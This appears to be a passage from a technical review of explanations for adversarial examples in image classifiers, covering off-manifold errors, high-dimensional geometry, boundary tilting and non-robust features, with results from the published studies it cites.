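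This is good evidence that off-manifold inputs cause most adversarial errors in Squiggles, but the noise experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. Noise training adds images to the distribution and also trains the network to produce the same output throughout the region around each image. PGD perturbations still caused far more errors than random noise of the same length, even though both were equally likely under the noisy training distribution.

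The remedy may not work on photographs either. When the researchers doubled the width and height of the drawings and doubled the attack's budget to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They note that a similar defence had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They still think the off-manifold explanation is sound, and say defences such as PixelDefend failed because it is hard to learn a good model of the manifold.

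### Errors inside the training distribution

If adversarial errors were only an out-of-distribution problem in the point sense, an attacker confined to the training distribution should find very few of them. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested this with about half a million computer-rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects, using camera and lighting settings from fixed ranges. Their search started from a picture the network classified correctly and tried nearby settings within those ranges until the network made an error.

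Searching over camera settings caused a ResNet18, a common image network, to make errors for 71% of the starting pictures, with an average change in camera position of 1.83%. Changing the lights caused errors for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Three transformers, a newer type of network, failed on 85% to 86% of the pictures in the camera search. None of these pictures had added noise, and the training data covered the whole range of settings.

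However, the networks were only 58% to 82% accurate on new pictures of the training objects, and a network that gets a quarter of pictures wrong will probably have errors near many of the ones it gets right.

Madan and colleagues found the same effect in more accurate networks on a much simpler task. The inputs were lists of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks with over 99% accuracy still had errors near almost every point unless the training set was very large. Increasing the inputs from 20 numbers to 100 raised the amount of data needed almost a hundredfold. With 500 numbers, even 10 million training points were not enough. With 100 numbers, adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 did not change the attack's success rate.

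The Adversarial Spheres experiment shows the effect in a network with no measurable test error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, drew points uniformly at random from two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere each point came from. The data distribution is therefore known exactly. All points on a given sphere are equally probable, and points off the spheres never occur.

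They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, where it made no errors. They then modified PGD to project the point back onto its sphere after every step. This attack found errors on the sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions.

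Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how errors can be so rare and so close to everything else. Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, p its accuracy there (at least 50%), n the number of dimensions, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then

d(E) ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(p) / √n )

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lowest fraction p of a bell curve. The proof has three steps:

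1. An older result in geometry shows which error set of a given size is farthest from a random point on average. It is a cap, a single round patch centred on a pole.
2. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies near its equator, whichever pole one picks. Each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for 500 dimensions.
3. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore has to start only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is about that far from it.

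Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer on average. Under the same approximation, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.21 when the error rate is one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles this limit. The theorem applies to any classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different architectures and found that their errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

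A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The classifier is perfect if each of the 500 coefficients αᵢ lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, but well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. On a typical point, the effects of the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards axes whose coefficients are wrong in the same direction, so that their effects add up.

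Ordinary training doesn't reliably fix this, because it minimises the average loss. When the researchers started this network with parameters that gave no errors, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. However, the same kind of network did learn a perfect boundary when it started from the usual random parameters and trained on unlimited fresh data.

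The theorem limits robustness only for classifiers that make some errors on the spheres. It doesn't show that such errors are unavoidable, so it is consistent with the result in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), which describes a method that gives an almost perfect, robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The method uses the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart.

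Real images are also less constrained than the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an error rate of 0.7% and found that its nearest errors were at an average L2 distance of 1.3. They also constructed an imaginary error set that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. A digit classifier's error rate therefore doesn't require its errors to be as close as they are. Kindermans and Staats add that a point in 500-dimensional space isn't an image or a sound, so no change to it can count as imperceptible.

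Still, the spheres are a clear counterexample to the idea that adversarial errors must lie off the manifold. They also show a gap in step 1 of the argument, because test accuracy is an average and doesn't guarantee a correct answer on an input that somebody has chosen, even inside the training distribution.

### What the label explains

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued for a broad version of the out-of-distribution view in a 2019 comment on a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues about the features that networks learn. They saw small adversarial perturbations as one case of a general problem, which is that models rely on superficial patterns that predict the label in the training data and fail when those patterns change. Adversarial examples, on this view, result from searching for the worst possible shift. They wanted researchers to study many kinds of shift instead of concentrating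 on tiny perturbations.

In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that perturbations within a norm budget are a very small part of what models should withstand, but point out that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved. A network may respond to a direction that is unrelated to the label on natural images, perhaps because it had too little data, or the perturbation may reverse a feature that helps classify natural images. They accept that the first can happen but argue from their experiments that standard attacks also exploit useful features. If so, some of these errors come from what the network correctly learned from its training distribution, and describing the input as unfamiliar leaves out part of the cause.

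Treating adversarial examples as out-of-distribution explains why a network can have high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, since the two are averages over different sets of inputs. It also explains why adversarial training would help only against perturbations like those it adds to the training distribution. This is consistent with the finding that networks trained on fast-gradient-sign examples remain vulnerable to PGD.

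The label "out-of-distribution" fits every adversarial error in the process sense, including those on the spheres, so it can't help choose between explanations. In the point sense, it fits most of the pixel attacks on Squiggles and none of the errors on the spheres. For photographs, the answer depends on density models that may be wrong.

Neither sense explains why the direction of a change matters so much, since random noise of the same size also takes an image off the manifold but does little harm. The two senses only partly explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Song and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data all lack training examples from the same regions, which would explain why they fail on the same inputs but not why they often assign the same wrong label. A lack of similar training examples also doesn't explain the confidence of the errors.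 If the only problem were that the network had no training examples like the altered panda, it might have spread its probability over many labels instead of concentrating it on "gibbon".

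## Geometric explanations of confident errors

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and picks a class by the sign of the total. Even this simple model can make confident errors after tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input, while withstanding random noise of the same size. For this reason, many researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the geometry of classifiers with thousands of inputs.

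### How small changes add up

Take a linear classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score s means "cat". The confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is what softmax gives for two classes when s is the "cat" logit minus the other logit.

Changing the value xᵢ by δᵢ shifts the score by wᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, that shift is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets the largest total by changing every value by the full ε and choosing the signs so that all the products push the score the same way:

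largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εnm

Here m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.05 and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the shift is about 4.8. If the score starts at 2, the classifier predicts "cat" with 88% confidence. The attack lowers the score to −2.8, and the classifier predicts "dog" with 94% confidence.

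Random changes of the same size barely move the score. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of the 3,072 contributions cancel out. When all the weights are the same size, the score typically moves by about 0.09. Choosing the signs so that every contribution pushes the score in the same direction moves it √3,072, or about 55, times as far, and this ratio grows with the number of inputs.

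The high confidence comes from the exponential in softmax. Each point of score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so a shift of 4.8 multiplies them by more than 120, enough to turn odds of 7 to 1 for "cat" into 17 to 1 for "dog". Confidence is below 90% only when the score is between −2.2 and 2.2, so an attacker who can move the score by 4.8 can cross that whole band.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail in the same way. Many of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers favour such nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method is exactly the attack described above. With a budget of 0.25, it fooled a linear MNIST classifier on 99.9% of digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Linearity could also explain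 why attacks transfer between models. If two models learn similar weights for the same task, the same pattern of signs will fool both.

Deep networks are not fully linear, though. Salvatore and colleagues note that the linear explanation does not easily explain why projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps, is a more effective attack than a single step.

### High confidence far from the data

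Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that networks made of ReLUs become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from anything they trained on. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
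2. Multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line, which can't re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the logits change in proportion to α, at different rates for different classes. The gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and confidence approaches 100%.

The theorem applies only to an unbounded input space, and pixel values cannot exceed 1. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on valid images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on test photographs, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. When they used PGD to alter the noise, average confidence rose to 100%, although the images still looked nothing like photographs.

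A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, computes its scores from the input's distance to stored training examples. Each example's contribution fades with distance, so all classes get nearly equal probability when the input is far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that RBF networks had low confidence on the adversarial examples they misclassified.

Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise images and on the worst-case image near each one. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on adversarial noise to 11.2% without increasing its test error. Its average confidence on adversarial photographs fell from 100% to 63.3%, even though it had never trained on any. The theorem concerns distant inputs, so it doesn't explain why the altered panda, which is very close to a real photograph, gets the wrong label. But these results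 suggest that the confidence of an error depends partly on architecture and training, and researchers can reduce that confidence without removing the error.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation. Their main objection is that if an image gets more pixels while the weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes, the score w·x grows as fast as the shift an attacker can cause, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. The changes needed to fool the classifier were equally visible at both sizes, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

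This objection shows that the cat-and-dog example assumes natural images differ little along the direction the classifier relies on, compared with how far an attacker can move them. With the example's weights, two images could differ in score by as much as 154 points, yet the cat's score was only 2. The attack works because this assumption holds, and high dimension alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

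A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs need not have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin showed this with images of 100 × 100 pixels, in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person couldn't tell the class of that image either.

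"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" attributes these errors to the angle of the decision boundary. Suppose all natural images lie on a sheet of paper, with cats on the left and dogs on the right, and the boundary is a wall that crosses the sheet between them. The wall can stand upright or lean until it almost touches the paper. Every natural image keeps its label as long as the wall crosses the sheet along the same line. But when the wall leans far enough, a small move off the paper can take an image across it.

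Tanay and Griffin measure how far a classifier's boundary tilts by the deviation angle, the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. A larger angle means stronger adversarial examples. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary has little effect on accuracy. In one calculation, where the data's variance along the tilt direction is a millionth of its variance across the boundary, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. But a point on the sheet where the data lie that was 1 unit from an untilted boundary would be only about 0.16 units from the boundary at 81°.

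They attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training set. For the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4° under strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. With weak regularisation, it was about 83°, and the weights looked like random noise.

Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The Squiggles network never trained on the same drawing twice, so it had little chance to memorise quirks of individual drawings, yet pixel attacks still ruined its accuracy.

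### Boundaries close to the data manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the tilted-boundary explanation to deep networks and curved manifolds. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold. It then forms shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. They argue that this is easier than winding a boundary between clusters within the manifold. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, but this steepness also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny perturbation.

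The dimpled manifold model would explain why a perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat image "guacamole" doesn't look green or mushy, because the attack moves the image off the manifold, away from both real cats and real guacamole. It would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, because adding attacked images thickens the manifold, so the decision boundary needs deeper dimples and sharper bends.

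Shamir and colleagues tested the model on artificial images from 128-dimensional manifolds in a 3,072-dimensional space. They divided the length of each attack step by the length of the part that lay along the manifold. A random direction would give a ratio of about 4.9. The average was 33 for one type of curved manifold and 18 for another, so the attack steps pointed away from the manifold much more strongly than random steps would.

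The evidence from photographs is weaker. There they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

| Images | Ratio for attacks | Ratio for a random direction | Extra distance factor for attacks along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.7 |

The attacks on photographs were almost entirely off the manifold, but a random direction would be too. The last column shows how many times farther an attack had to go when it stayed on the manifold. If the network's gradient pointed in a random direction, that factor would roughly match the one in the third column, and for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it does. So the figures fit both the dimpled manifold model and a network whose slope off the manifold arose by chance.

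Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how chance could produce such a slope. They study a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLUs, and train only the weights of that layer. All the data lie on a flat subspace, leaving ℓ directions perpendicular to it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Before training, every weight has a small random value.
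2. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of the training images. Those images have no component off the subspace, so the change has none either.
3. The part of the weights that points off the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value.
4. On clean data, this part has no effect. If an attacker moves the image off the subspace, it affects the output.

With high probability, the gradient off the subspace has a length of at least

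√( (k/m) × ℓ/(2d) )

where k is the number of hidden units active for the image. If half the units are active and 90% of directions lie off the subspace, the bound is about 0.47. At that slope, a step of length 2 changes the output by about 1, while an image with 3,072 values of around 1 has a length of about 55.

A second theorem proves that an adversarial example exists, which a steep slope alone does not guarantee because units may switch on or off as the input changes. It also proves that the same direction works for every image on the subspace, though the step size depends on the image. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits a network with 3,072 inputs to about eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique.

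Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation both reduce the slope off the subspace. L2 regularisation shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that the data never change. In an experiment on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, attacks off the subspace needed larger perturbations when the starting weights were smaller, while attacks along it were hardly affected.

The theorems don't cover curved manifolds, and real photographs don't lie exactly on a subspace. The 216 most important directions account for 95% of CIFAR-10's variance, and the remaining 5% would train the other weights to some extent. The theorems also seem to conflict with an earlier result by Shamir and colleagues, in which the attack steps stayed almost entirely within a flat 128-dimensional manifold. This is consistent with the theorems if the starting weights are small or the regularisation is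 strong, so a difference in training settings may explain the discrepancy.

Transfer is harder to explain this way. Two networks with different random starting weights should have unrelated slopes off the subspace, so an attack on one should rarely fool the other. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main mystery their model leaves open.

### Errors in random noise

Small random noise rarely fools a network, but heavy noise sometimes does. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the error rate under heavy noise to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

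Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. For 3,072 values, the total change has a length of about 55σ. Now suppose that the decision boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the clean image must be

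d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, as in the theorem for Adversarial Spheres. For an error rate of 1%, it gives −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original input, while a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change about 24 times smaller than the typical noise.

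Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a photograph of a panda to be labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 away. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at a distance of 0.189, and an attack free to choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. Some errors can therefore be much closer than the flat-boundary estimate for a single label.

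For noisy images, the link can be proved. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary attains this bound. Like the theorem in Adversarial Spheres, this result follows from how probability concentrates in high dimensions. It applies only to images that are already noisy, so the claim about clean photographs rests on the experiments.

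Training results support the connection. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy under noise, and training on noise moderately improved robustness to attack. Several defences that had seemed robust only because they disrupted the attacker's gradients did not improve accuracy under noise. One clear exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations but did no better on noise.

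This helps explain why errors can be rare in noise and still be close to almost every image. It also ties adversarial examples to a familiar out-of-distribution failure, in which a network trained on clean photographs has to classify grainy ones. But it doesn't explain why networks make errors on noise. Even a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified only 77.5% of new noisy images correctly, compared with 99.9% of noisy training images.

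### Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable

Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2018, which applies even to classifiers that make no errors on clean data. Their images fill the unit cube, in which every value runs from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, and suppose that the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

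1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A change of length 1 averages about 4.6 levels out of 255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image and less than one level in an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

The formula gives a useful guarantee only when U is small, but real classes don't fill the cube. If a class occupied only half the range of each of 3,072 values, its density would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which means changing each value by nearly half its range.

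Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how much space real classes occupy. They fitted the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the main directions of variation, and expressed its volume as e^(−λn) for n input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. These values are rough because computing the volumes required many altered copies of each photograph, but they are so large that the guaranteed probability falls far below zero for any perturbation of realistic size.

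The theorem is therefore uninformative about these photographs, and a robust classifier may be possible. High dimension could still make attacks easier in practice. To test this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with various architectures and defences. As resolution rose, an attacker consistently needed a smaller average squared change per value to fool a network on 90% of images. For an undefended classifier that used CLIP, this average fell tenfold.

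Part of this trend arises because the measure averages over all the values. In the CLIP case, the number of values grew 39-fold, so the perturbation's total L2 length roughly doubled even though the average change fell. Tanay and Griffin found no such fall, but they enlarged small digits, which adds pixels without adding detail. The larger photographs contained fine detail that the smaller ones lacked, and networks may have relied on it.

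Making a network assign a particular wrong label took only slightly larger changes to the input than causing an arbitrary error, and the difference shrank at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### The size of the region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues look beyond the neighbourhood of each photograph to everything that a network would confidently call a cat. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images that it assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

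PM(c) = { x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of input values. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly move it up the gradient of ln p(c | x), clipping every value to between 0 and 1, and stop when confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

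PR = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and 3,072 if all 3,072 directions have equal variance. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the dimension grows. For networks, this estimate gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

| Set of CIFAR-10-sized images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
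|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class in an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class in the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The gap is even larger for ImageNet. A class in an ordinary network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. CLIP gave similar results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of gibberish, and in both cases the samples looked like static.

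Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the region a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, so any photograph of a dog is close to some part of it. They call the mismatch between this region and the human concept of a cat "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

Tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% supported two predictions. More robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and the sampling procedure had to move farther from the starting noise to reach them. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80 for those classes. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

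### Whether dimension is the cause

The correlation is clear, but it doesn't establish that high dimension makes networks vulnerable, because nobody changed the dimension of these networks while holding everything else fixed. Adversarial training could lower the dimension as a side effect. It trains a network to keep the same classification when an image changes slightly, so a noise image has to change a great deal before the network confidently classifies it as a horse. Images that have changed that much may share more structure.

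The sampling method also links dimension to vulnerability. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, its samples are still mostly noise and will have a ratio close to that. The ordinary network's ratio of 3,060 therefore partly reflects how little the noise had to change. For the same reason, the correlation between dimension and distance from the starting noise isn't independent support for the theory. Distances measured from natural photographs closely tracked those measured from noise, and this separate check is more informative.

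The 90% threshold is also a problem because ordinary networks often have at least 95% confidence on test images, while robust ones typically have 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly. The images that pass are therefore routine for an ordinary network but exceptional for a robust one. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant would change which images pass without changing any label or the network's robust accuracy. How much the measured dimension would change is unknown.

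Dimension alone also gives little information about distance, since a tiny ball can have as many dimensions as a huge one. Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid and calculate its squared distance from a random point. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The smaller figure corresponds to a distance of about 7, while the longest perturbation within the usual L∞ budget has a length of 1.74. The model gives the right trend but overestimates the distances at which real attacks succeed.

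A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its perceptual manifolds remain almost full-dimensional. One of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across the ten classes and its samples still looked like noise.

None of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension. A direct test would add a penalty on it to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack. If the accuracy rose, that would be much stronger evidence that dimension is a cause.

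## Explanations from the features a network learns

Geometry can show how a small change crosses a decision boundary, but it doesn't explain well why separately trained networks often make the same mistake. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that such networks have learned the same patterns. On their account, photographs contain patterns that are too faint for people to see but help predict the label. A network trained for accuracy uses these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny perturbation.

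### Useful features and fragile ones

The formal definitions cover two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution.

- A feature is **ρ-useful** if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, meaning that it correlates with the label.
- It is **γ-robustly useful** if E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, meaning that it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to every input.
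- It is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then make it point to the wrong label on average.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker can change either number by 0.2.

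| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The second number, x₂, predicts the label better than the first, x₁, until somebody attacks it. The most accurate classifier computes x₁ + 40x₂ and checks the sign. A typical input from the positive class scores 5, and lowering x₂ by 0.2 reduces the score to −3, which changes the predicted class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the classifier from using x₂.

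Ilyas and colleagues analyse problems of this kind mathematically. For small L2 budgets, they prove that adversarial training learns the correct class averages but overestimates the variance, and that each true variance σ² becomes

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ generally falls as the budget grows. The overestimate is proportionally largest where the true variance is small. If 1/λ is 0.1 in the example, the weight on x₂ falls from 40 times the weight on x₁ to about the same weight.

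*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) adapts the definitions to more than two classes. Under the adapted definitions, a feature for one class is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.

### A training set with the fragile features removed

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this by letting an adversarially trained network decide which features to keep:

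1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the values in its last hidden layer for image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random.
3. Adjust the second image's pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to bring its hidden values as close as possible to g(x).
4. Label the result y.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way and test it on real photographs.

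Features that the robust network ignores should stay as they were in the randomly chosen image, so they can't be used to predict y. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
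| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

With only the images changed, ordinary training produced a much more robust network, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. This network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of the gap comes from a distribution shift between the altered images and real ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on new images built the same way and about 48% on real photographs.

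Later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made their own version of the robustified set and found 12.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and concluded that the set still contains non-robust features.

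### A training set that looks mislabelled

The other experiment keeps the fragile features and makes everything visible misleading:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every deer gets "dog".
3. Use PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to alter the image until the network assigns it the target class.
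4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the training set now contains cats labelled "deer".
5. Train a new network on this set and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets, compared with 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

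The next-class version is the stronger test. A network that learned from the visible content would call a real deer "dog", because every deer in its training set had that label. To answer "deer", a network must have learned from the perturbations on the cats, and the patterns it learned must also appear in real photographs of deer. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next-class label 16.2% of the time. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the next-class label 65.5% of the time.

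Eric Wallace suggested that this might be distillation, in which a new network copies an old one through the labels it assigns. In their published replies, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but said it supports their account. The new network can have a different architecture, so it isn't copying weights. If it copies the features the old network used, and those features work on clean photographs, the perturbations must contain useful features.

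Non-robust features may also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.

### What this predicts about transfer

If two networks rely on the same fragile features, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both and push both towards the same wrong label. This would explain why their wrong labels match, whereas the out-of-distribution explanation can account only for both networks being wrong.

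Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five architectures on the next-class set made with a ResNet-50 and measuring how well each then classified clean photographs. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The pattern also held when they counted only errors that matched the attacker's target. Five architectures is a small sample, but the results could easily have contradicted the theory.

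Whether attacks transfer between networks seems to depend more on how the networks learn than on their architecture. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well among three architectures trained on labels. But even when two networks had the same architecture, attacks transferred poorly if one was trained on labels and the other by a self-supervised method, which learns from images without labels.

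*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks also transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, because these classifiers are sensitive to the same regions of an image. This fits early CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues, in which an adversarially trained network was fooled more often by examples made on another such network than by examples made on an ordinary one. But the 2026 study found only weak transfer between ordinary classifiers, which weighs against the idea that ordinary classifiers all use the same fragile features. Transfer rates vary widely with the attack and the pair of networks.

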